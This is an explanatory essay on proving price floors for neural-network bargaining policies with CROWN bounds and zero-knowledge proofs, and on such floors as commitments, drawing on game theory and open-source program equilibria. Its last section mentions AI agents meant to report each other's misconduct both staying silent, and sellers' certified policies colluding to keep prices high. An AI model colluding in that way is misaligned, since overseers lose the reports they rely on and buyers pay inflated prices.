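All the certificates so far require the buyer to see the weights, which could cost the seller more than the proof is worth. In the running example, a buyer with the weights can work out that the ask at the deadline is 50, whatever they bid. They can then bid nothing, wait until t = 1 and pay 50, when they might otherwise have accepted 58 at t = 0.8 or raised their bid in the hope of a concession. They can also work out that a very low bid at half time brings a lower ask than a middling one.

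A larger network's formula would be harder to read, but the buyer could instead run a copy against thousands of bidding plans and choose the one that brings the lowest price. If the seller publishes only the floor, "never below 45", the buyer doesn't learn that the lowest ask is 50 or how to get it.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons to keep the weights secret. They can be valuable property, and they can leak information about the training data, which for a seller might include past deals. The paper notes that recent certification tools are fast but reveal information about the model, and cites TorchLean and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) as examples. The three inequalities in the seller's own certificate, for instance, nearly spell out the pricing rule.

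The seller could show the weights to an auditor, who would check the certificate and report the result. This is simple and may be good enough, but the buyer has to trust the auditor to report honestly, and the seller has to trust the auditor to keep the weights secret.

### Proving a bound without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Zhong and colleagues built a system called PANDA that proves CROWN bounds this way. PANDA relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short piece of data that reveals nothing about the network's weights but prevents the owner from later claiming they were different.

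For a price floor, the protocol would run as follows:

1. The seller and buyer agree on the input region, the network's layout and the threshold.
2. The seller runs CROWN privately and records every intermediate result, including the limits on each neuron, the lines that enclose each ReLU, and the coefficients at each step of the backward substitution.
3. The seller commits to the weights and to this record.
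4. The seller produces a proof that each step in the record follows from the previous ones, and that the final bound meets the threshold.
5. The buyer checks the proof against the commitments.

The search for good lines happens outside the cryptography, as with an ordinary certificate. For a ReLU, PANDA proves only that the upper line meets the ReLU's graph at both limits and that the lower line passes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1. A small extension allows any slope between 0 and 1, as α-CROWN requires.

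Curved functions such as the sigmoid need more care, because a line could be above the curve at every tested point and cross it elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues showed that checking four points is enough. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest at one end of the interval or at a point where the two have the same slope, and a sigmoid has at most two such points. This would be useful for policies that, like Chang's, end in a sigmoid.

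The cryptographic part uses two kinds of proof. One shows that hidden matrices satisfy an equation, such as one matrix being the product of two others. The other shows that hidden numbers appear in a public table. For example, a number that appears in a table of whole numbers from zero upwards can't be negative. Both kinds of proof work with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result. It also proves each later rounding step correct by showing that the remainder is in the allowed range.

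Zhong and colleagues measured the times on a single processor core.

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP medical, one hidden layer of 128 | 23.0 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| LunarLander, two hidden layers of 64 | 36.6 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Digit classifier, three hidden layers of 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same with sigmoids | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |

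The digit classifier has 2.9 million weights and biases. An earlier system, FairProof, considers every on-off pattern of the neurons and failed on a classifier with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. PANDA's computation, like CROWN's, grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

LunarLander is a small network that controls a simulated spacecraft, and its hidden layers are the same size as those in a freight haulier's bargaining policy. A haulier could apparently prove a bound once, in under a minute, and each customer could then check it in a second or two. This assumes that CROWN's bound is good enough. On LunarLander, CROWN certified only 18 of the 100 claims tested, and PANDA can't prove anything that CROWN can't.

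For the two-neuron seller, PANDA could prove a floor of 40 but not 45. The seller could prove 45 by splitting the time range in two and giving a separate proof for each part, with the same commitment to the weights. CROWN's bound is about 48.6 for t up to 0.75 and 46 after that. PANDA currently gives every input the same range, so it would need a small change to allow this split. With many inputs, the number of separate proofs could become impractical.

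Rounding is a more serious limitation. PANDA proves that the rounded calculation satisfies its rules, but Zhong and colleagues haven't proved that this implies a true bound for any network, even the rounded one. In their tests with 14-bit numbers, PANDA's bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by less than 0.3% on all the ReLU networks, and by up to 6.3% with curved functions. A difference of 0.3% would be harmless with a margin of five units, but they tested honestly trained networks, so the results don't protect a buyer from a dishonest owner.

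The published program also doesn't hide anything yet, because for simplicity it uses versions of the cryptographic methods that lack the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues expect the full versions to increase the proving time by only a small factor, but they warn against using the current program to protect secret weights. Even the full version would reveal the number and size of the layers, unless the owner added dummy neurons.

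Azkaban, a competing system also from 2026, handles rounding more rigorously. It produces zero-knowledge proofs for DeepZono, another method of propagating bounds, and widens the intervals enough to guarantee that rounding can't make the result unsound. According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is faster and its proofs are much smaller. For a price floor, Azkaban's guarantee seems to matter more than PANDA's speed, since the seller needs to produce the proof only once and the buyer may know nothing about the seller.

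A third 2026 system, SecureCROWN, has the two parties compute the bound together, so the buyer can also hide which situations they are asking about. It assumes the model's owner follows the protocol honestly, and the result convinces only the buyer who took part. A seller who wants to convince many buyers would do better with a proof that anyone can check.

Because a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, the buyer learns only that the stated claim is true and can't look for violations outside the proved region or test other claims. If the proof leaves out the last hundredth of the negotiation, the buyer can see the gap but can't find out what the network does there.

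### Tying each offer to the verified network

A proof about a network is of little use if the seller bargains with a different one. The seller solves part of this problem by publishing a commitment to the network's weights before the negotiation, and the proof of the floor refers to that commitment. With each offer, the seller includes a second zero-knowledge proof, called a proof of inference, that the committed network returns exactly this price in the current situation.

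Suppose the buyer bids 0.6 at t = 0.8. The seller asks 58 and proves that the committed network returns 58 for those inputs. The buyer knows the time and their own bid, so they can confirm that the seller used the right inputs. If the network also took a private input, such as the seller's remaining stock, the seller would have to commit to that too and prove that it lies within the region covered by the proof of the floor.

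Research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning has concentrated on inference and training, so the second proof builds on more existing work than the first. It should also need less computation, because it covers one run of the network instead of a backward substitution for every layer.

The proof of the floor and the proof of inference should use the same arithmetic. If the floor is proved for the network with rounded weights but the seller computes prices with the original weights, the floor may not hold for those prices. When the proof of inference also covers the rounded network, that network's output is the price the buyer receives, so a sound bound on the output applies directly to the offers. PANDA doesn't yet provide such a bound.

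These proofs let the buyer detect a switch of networks, but they can't prevent one. A buyer who receives an ask of 44 without a valid proof knows that the offer didn't come from the verified policy, but may be happy to accept it. A marketplace could refuse to pass on offers without proofs, but to enforce a simple price floor it could instead reject every ask below 45, which requires no cryptography.

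Proofs of inference are more useful for claims that no single offer can confirm or refute, such as the rule that a higher bid never brings a lower ask. The buyer sees only the ask for the bid they made, so neither they nor a marketplace could check the rule from the offers. They could rely on it only if someone had proved it for the whole network and each offer demonstrably came from that network.

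## Whether a certified floor works as a bargaining commitment

A party makes a commitment in bargaining when it removes some of its own options to change what the other party does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, who collects $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, and so would do better not to buy. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

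A certified floor could do the same for a seller. Suppose the two-neuron seller's reservation value is 45, its cost for the good, and the buyer values the good at 80. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, and they have a surplus of 35 to divide.

### Disclosure and commitment

Schelling distinguishes proving a fact, as a firm does when it uses audited books to show its costs, from making something true, as a house buyer does when he bets a third party that he won't pay above a set price. The bet changes what the buyer is willing to pay.

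Like the audited books, a proof that the seller never asks below 45 mainly shows the buyer roughly where the seller's limit is. The seller would refuse to sell for less anyway, so the floor removes no option it would want to use. The proof helps the seller if the buyer had expected a lower limit, but it may also prompt a bid of 46.

A floor of 65 removes a useful option. If the deadline arrives and the buyer won't pay more than 50, a seller without the floor would gain 5 by giving in and nothing by refusing. A buyer who holds out is counting on the seller to give in, and the floor makes that impossible.

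The certificate doesn't show whether the floor is simply the seller's cost or a commitment to hold out for more. A seller with a cost of 30 could prove a floor of 45, and for that seller the floor would be a commitment.

A floor changes the buyer's best reply. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller's cost is 45 and can make the final bid. The seller accepts any bid that covers its cost, unless it has a floor, in which case it rejects any bid below the floor.

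| Floor the buyer believes in | Buyer's best final bid | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| 40 | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 65 | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| 85 | no acceptable bid | 0 | 0 |

A floor of 40 adds nothing, because the buyer already knows that the seller won't go below 45. The original network has a true minimum of 50, but its CROWN bound is only 40. A buyer who sees only that bound bids 45, the seller refuses, and both lose the sale. The seller is as inflexible as it would be with a proof of 50, but gains nothing from it. Schelling describes a commitment that the other side can't see as a needless surrender of flexibility. Two splits raise the certified bound from 40 to 50, which is worth 5 to the seller in this example.

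The last row shows the danger of setting the floor too high, and a seller rarely knows what the buyer would pay. Suppose six buyers in ten value the good at 60 and the rest at 80. A floor of 60 earns the seller 15 from every buyer. A floor of 65 earns 20 from only four buyers in ten, or 8 on average. Even a floor of 80 averages only 14.

### The argument and its premises

The case for treating a certified floor as a commitment rests on six premises:

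1. The certified bound is sound.
2. The verified network makes every offer.
3. Every situation that arises lies in the input region.
4. Nothing overrides the network.
5. The buyer checks the proof before choosing what to do.
6. The buyer gains by adapting to the floor.

If all six are true, a buyer who values the good at 80 and sees a certified floor of 65 will stop holding out for less.

Soundness can fail because verifiers have bugs and deployed networks round their results. A checked certificate with a small margin removes most of this risk. The remaining risk matters more in bargaining than in ordinary testing because the buyer chooses the bids. Random tests might almost never trigger a fault that lowers the ask from 65 to 50, but a buyer who found it would gain 15.

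The seller could also prove a floor for one network and bargain with another. Cryptographic proofs can reveal such a switch but not prevent it, so someone else has to enforce the floor. In the house example, the third party enforces the buyer's commitment by collecting $5,000 if the buyer breaks it.

A seller could similarly deposit a bond that it forfeits if it sells below 65. If the bond were only 10, the seller would still accept a bid of 60, since it would gain 15 on the sale and lose 10. In fact, the buyer would only need to bid a little over 55. To hold the price at 65, the bond must be at least 20, which is the seller's whole gain at that price.

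The buyer may also try to take the negotiation outside the input region, for example by waiting until after the deadline. The seller can prevent this by refusing to trade outside the region, or by moving any out-of-range input to the nearest limit before the network uses it. Terms that aren't inputs are harder to deal with. If the seller asks 65 and adds free delivery worth 10, the real price is 55, and no bound on the network's output covers that. Schelling noticed the same weakness in wage negotiations, where fringe benefits with no clear wage equivalent give a committed party a way out. To rule this out, the parties would have to fix the list of terms in advance.

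### What could override the network

The most direct override is the seller's rule for accepting bids, which a floor on asks doesn't cover. If the seller would accept a bid of 50, the buyer can ignore the asks and keep bidding 50. The remedy is to verify the asks and the acceptance rule together, or to add a fixed rule that rejects any bid below 65.

The seller could also replace the whole policy. Installing new software takes minutes, so a buyer who can wait has little reason to treat the current network's floor as final. Schelling describes a solution in which a negotiator sends a messenger with fixed instructions and stays too far away to change them before time runs out. A marketplace could similarly lock each seller's policy until the negotiation ends.

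Renegotiation is harder to rule out, because after a failed negotiation the two sides could still share a surplus of 35. A bond doesn't necessarily prevent it. Schelling points out that the other side can offer the third party a small payment to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to settle on terms that leave the third party with nothing. The commitment is stronger if the third party is hard to reach, if there are many third parties, or if the third party is an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A large marketplace might have such a reputation to protect.

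The floor is also a weaker commitment if a person can overrule the network. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of AI agents, and human oversight and limits on commitment power among the possible remedies. But if the seller's side can override a floor that was set too high, the buyer has a reason to hold out even when the floor is well chosen. A compromise would be to allow changes to the floor only between negotiations.

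Unlike most of the commitments that Schelling studied, a proven floor has the advantage that it doesn't need to rest on a principle or a round number. A verifier can prove a floor of 64.37 as easily as one of 65. Schelling's commitments usually needed such a basis because it is hard to believe that a union would strike for $2.07½ an hour but not for $2.02¼.

### Whether the buyer looks, and whether adapting pays

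A certificate that arrives after the buyer has made a final bid can't affect that bid, and some buyers may deliberately avoid seeing one. Schelling observes that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't stop that party from making its own. A seller can respond by publishing the floor early or by using a marketplace that displays it next to every ask.

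Even a buyer who has seen the floor may not agree to pay it. If the floor is 65, a buyer who values the good at 60 loses nothing by walking away. A buyer who values it at 80 would gain 15 by paying 65, but may refuse out of anger, a possibility Schelling also allows for.

Refusing can also be rational if the two will trade again. It costs the buyer 15 today, but if it persuades the seller to return to a minimum of 50, the buyer saves 15 on every later purchase, and two purchases would more than make up for the loss. Refusing works only if the seller can change its policy in response, so a floor that lasts for years is a stronger commitment than one the seller sets for each sale. It also works poorly against a seller with thousands of customers, since one buyer's refusal will hardly affect the seller's decision.

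### When the buyer can't see the policy clearly

Economists have studied the value of a commitment that the other side observes imperfectly or must pay to observe. Their results apply to a seller choosing between the original network, which accepts bids as low as 50, and the same network clipped at 65. The buyer either pays 65 or makes a final bid of 50. Suppose adopting the floor costs the seller 1, for example in testing. Each cell gives the seller's gain followed by the buyer's.

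| Seller's policy | Buyer pays 65 | Buyer makes a final bid of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 20, 15 | 5, 30 |
| Floor of 65 | 19, 15 | −1, 0 |

If the buyer can see the policy, they pay 65 when there is a floor and bid 50 when there isn't. The seller therefore adopts the floor and gains 19 instead of 5. If the buyer can't see the policy, the seller earns more with the original network than with the floor, whatever the buyer does. The buyer can work this out, so they bid 50.

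*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) reaches a similar conclusion about people who hire agents to act for them. A contract that outsiders can't observe doesn't work as a precommitment if everyone knows that both parties have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual incentive problems between them. It can work when these conditions fail. A network has no preferences that differ from its owner's, so a seller shouldn't expect a hidden floor to change how the buyer bids.

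Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of committing first. Suppose the buyer receives a signal about the seller's policy that is right 99% of the time. If the seller always adopted the floor, the buyer would know this, treat any signal that the floor was absent as an error, and pay 65 regardless. But then the seller could save 1 by dropping the floor. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own, so the seller cannot always adopt the floor in equilibrium. There is an equilibrium in which the seller never adopts it, which returns the seller's gain to 5.

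Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this depends on ruling out random choices. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to that under perfect observation. In that equilibrium of the seller's game, the seller adopts the floor 99% of the time. The buyer pays 65 whenever the signal indicates a floor, and 93% of the time when it doesn't. The seller gains 18.99 on average, almost the full 19.

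It isn't clear which equilibrium real bargainers would reach. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example, and only one always led to the outcome with commitment. The results were more favourable to commitment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory test of four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

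The reply also has limits in other settings. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that at least one noise-free outcome generally survives small noise, even with many players, if the payoffs have no special structure such as exact ties. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that this result fails when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. A seller who needs a certificate from the only available auditor might be in that position.

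### A proof that can be missing but not wrong

A certificate differs from a noisy signal because a sound method never certifies a false floor, although it can fail to certify a true one. Suppose the verifier proves a share s of true floors and the seller pays for the floor before knowing whether the proof will succeed.

A buyer who sees a certificate can't dismiss it as an error, so they pay 65. Even if the buyer bids 50 whenever there is no certificate, adopting the floor earns the seller an average of 20s − 1, which is more than 5 when s exceeds 0.3. Above that level, never adopting the floor is no longer an equilibrium, so soundness removes the bad outcome in Bagwell's analysis.

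Bagwell's reasoning still applies to missing certificates. If the seller always adopted the floor, the buyer would assume that any missing certificate was due to a verifier failure and pay 65. The seller could then again save 1 by dropping the floor. The seller therefore has to randomise unless the verifier always succeeds.

| Share of true floors proved | How often the seller adopts the floor | Seller's average gain |
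|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | 5 |
| 40% | 63% | 15 |
| 60% | 71% | 17.9 |
| 90% | 91% | 18.8 |
| 100% | always | 19 |

A fairly weak verifier is thus enough to get most of the benefit. A seller can usually do better, because it learns whether the proof succeeded before the negotiation starts. It can use only certified networks, or clip its asks at 65 so that even interval propagation always proves the floor. A missing certificate then suggests that there is no floor, so the buyer can safely bid 50.

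A sound certificate doesn't help if the buyer never checks it. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) found that when followers must pay to see what the leader has done, the leader loses the whole value of commitment in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the payment. A buyer who is certain of the floor won't pay to confirm it, so the seller has no reason to keep it. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to many standard games, but finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

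Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that such results rarely apply in practice because they require the follower to be certain of what the leader did. A follower with any doubt has a reason to look. In their numerical example, the leader always commits in equilibrium if the follower has at least a 75% chance of observing the leader's choice.

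The two-policy seller needs far fewer buyers to check the certificate. By dropping the floor, the seller gains 1 if the buyer doesn't check but loses 14 if the buyer does. Always keeping the floor is an equilibrium if at least one buyer in 15 checks, and it is the only equilibrium if more than three in ten do. This requirement seems easy to meet, because checking a certificate for a small network takes little time and buyers who don't know the seller have good reason to be suspicious.

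Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, similarly found that the value of commitment depends on what the follower can learn. Commitment loses all its value in their contests, where the follower can pay to see only how much effort the leader made. It keeps its value in their tournaments, where the follower can pay to see how effective that effort was, which is uncertain in advance, provided the cost of observing is low enough.

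A version of the noise problem also arises in bargaining. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), one party claims part of a surplus, and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or rejecting it. The two sides know each other's preferences but still sometimes fail to agree, though less often as the signal becomes more precise. This result assumes that any claim can produce any signal. A sound certificate violates that assumption, because a policy whose minimum offer is 50 can't receive a certificate of 65. The problem could still arise over terms that the buyer can't judge precisely, such as the quality of the good.

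A floor also leaves most of the policy unseen. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, considers games in which a player can observe some aspects of another's action but not all. Here, the buyer knows that the ask won't fall below 65, but not whether or when it will reach 65. The seller has made no commitment within the range from 65 to 80, so those prices are still open to ordinary bargaining.

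### Two floors at once

Buyers can use range analysis too. Suppose the seller proves that it will never sell below 65, and the buyer proves that it will never pay more than 60. Both proofs are correct and both parties keep their word, so there is no sale and they lose the surplus of 35. Schelling describes the same danger in a case where two parties mail each other binding final offers and the letters cross.

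The outcome depends on which side publishes its limit first. If the seller is first, the buyer does better by paying 65 than by binding itself to 60. If the buyer is first, the seller should accept 60. Each side therefore has a reason to publish quickly, so a built-in limit that takes no time to prove has an advantage over one that needs a long search.

When neither bargainer can see what the other is doing, both have to take a risk. Suppose that if neither commits, they agree on 62.5, the midpoint of 45 and 80.

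| | Buyer doesn't commit | Buyer commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't commit | 17.5, 17.5 | 15, 20 |
| Seller commits to 65 | 20, 15 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to commit if the other doesn't, and to stay flexible if the other commits. In the equilibrium where both randomise with the same probability, each commits one time in seven, so both commit and lose the deal about 2% of the time. With more ambitious limits, such as a seller's floor of 75 and a buyer's ceiling of 50, each commits five times in seven, and they lose the deal 51% of the time.

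Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, formally modeled such collisions. Two parties make demands, and either can then back down at a cost known only to that party. Rohan Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed disagreement can occur, and that it is possible in every equilibrium when high costs of backing down are unlikely. So making most commitments easy to abandon doesn't necessarily remove the risk of disagreement.

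A later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), gives a more hopeful result for parties that can try again. Both sides announce demands in each round. If the demands are incompatible, either side can concede, at a cost that rises with the amount it gives up. If neither concedes, they make new demands in another round. Some equilibria involve delay, but the parties agree without delay if they always avoid plans that both would rather replace. As conceding becomes very costly, the agreements between such parties converge on a single division of the surplus, which depends on their patience and the ratio of their concession costs.

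With a floor of 65 and a ceiling of 60, the gap is 5, so conceding costs either side 5k in the linear version of this model. The seller would gain 15 from a sale at 60, so it prefers conceding to losing the deal permanently as long as k is below 3. The buyer's calculation is the same. A floor that nobody can override corresponds to an unlimited k, and if it also never expires, the two sides can't try again after a collision. An expiry date would let them try again, but it would also give the buyer a reason to wait.

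### Programs that read each other's code

A policy could avoid some collisions by making its commitment depend on the other side's policy. Open-source game theory studies programs that do this. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting. An equilibrium between the players' choices of program is called a program equilibrium.

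The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, neither can gain by changing programs, because the other player's program would then defect. But even a harmless difference in the code makes the check fail.

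*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs about each other's behaviour. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof checker is sound, no program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

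Two copies of DUPOC both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Their code guarantees that they will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a guarantee of this form implies that a proof of cooperation exists. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that accounts for the limit on proof length.

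The length limit has the same effect as a verifier's time limit. A related program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects. A buyer who pays 65 when a certificate is missing takes a similar risk, while one who first demands a certificate behaves more like DUPOC.

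A seller's program could ask 62.5 if it can prove that the buyer's program will pay 62.5, and otherwise hold out for 65. If the buyer's program offers 62.5 when it can prove that the seller's program will accept, and otherwise holds at 60, the two could reach an agreement, whereas unconditional limits of 65 and 60 would prevent one. The parties would still have to choose the same target price. If the seller's program looks for agreement at 65 and the buyer's at 60, neither finds a proof and there is no deal.

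Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's weights are practically incomprehensible to other agents, so they write policies as source code and use language models to interpret the opponent's program. Source code is easier to read, but a language model's interpretation of it isn't a proof. They also note that no algorithm can verify arbitrary programs. That limit doesn't apply to the seller's floor, because complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks.

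### More transparency, more cooperation and more collusion

A certified floor reveals only part of a policy, so it is more transparent than an unseen program but less transparent than fully open code. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues published *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, which tests levels of transparency between these two extremes. They used eight programs, including versions of DUPOC and CUPOD, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1.

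Each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to each of the eight programs being its opponent. The transparency level, which ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this belief removes. The caution setting is the probability a program must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues tested nine levels of caution and two kinds of information, one based on similarities in the programs' behavior and the other on similarities in their code. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

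| Caution | Kind of information | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | either | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural information, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling.

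These thresholds come from eight hand-written programs in a simple game, so they aren't a guide to how much of a bargaining policy a seller should reveal. Some outcomes also depend on an open question about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold.

A theorem in the same work, more directly relevant to certificates, shows that if both players can switch to any action without changing what the other observes, transparency leaves the game's possible outcomes unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example, because a program tested on some inputs can behave differently on the rest. A range proof covers every input in its region, so the seller can't secretly go below the floor there. It can still secretly change its offers as long as they stay at or above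 the floor.

The study uses cooperation as a model of collusion, as when two AI agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct both stay silent. Sellers could also use certified floors to collude. Suppose two sellers, each with a cost of 45, compete for the buyer who values the good at 80. If both ask 65, each makes the sale half the time and gains 10 on average. Either could ask 64 instead and gain 19, so competition pushes the price down towards 45.

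An unconditional floor wouldn't stop sellers from undercutting each other, because a seller whose rival can't go below 65 does best by asking slightly less. But each seller could adopt a policy that keeps its price at 65 only while the rival has a certificate for the same conditional policy. A seller that dropped the policy would then free its rival to lower its price too. If both kept the policy, the buyer would pay 65 for a good whose price might have fallen close to 45 under competition. A marketplace could make this arrangement harder by showing certificates only to buyers, although a seller might get around the rule by posing as a buyer.
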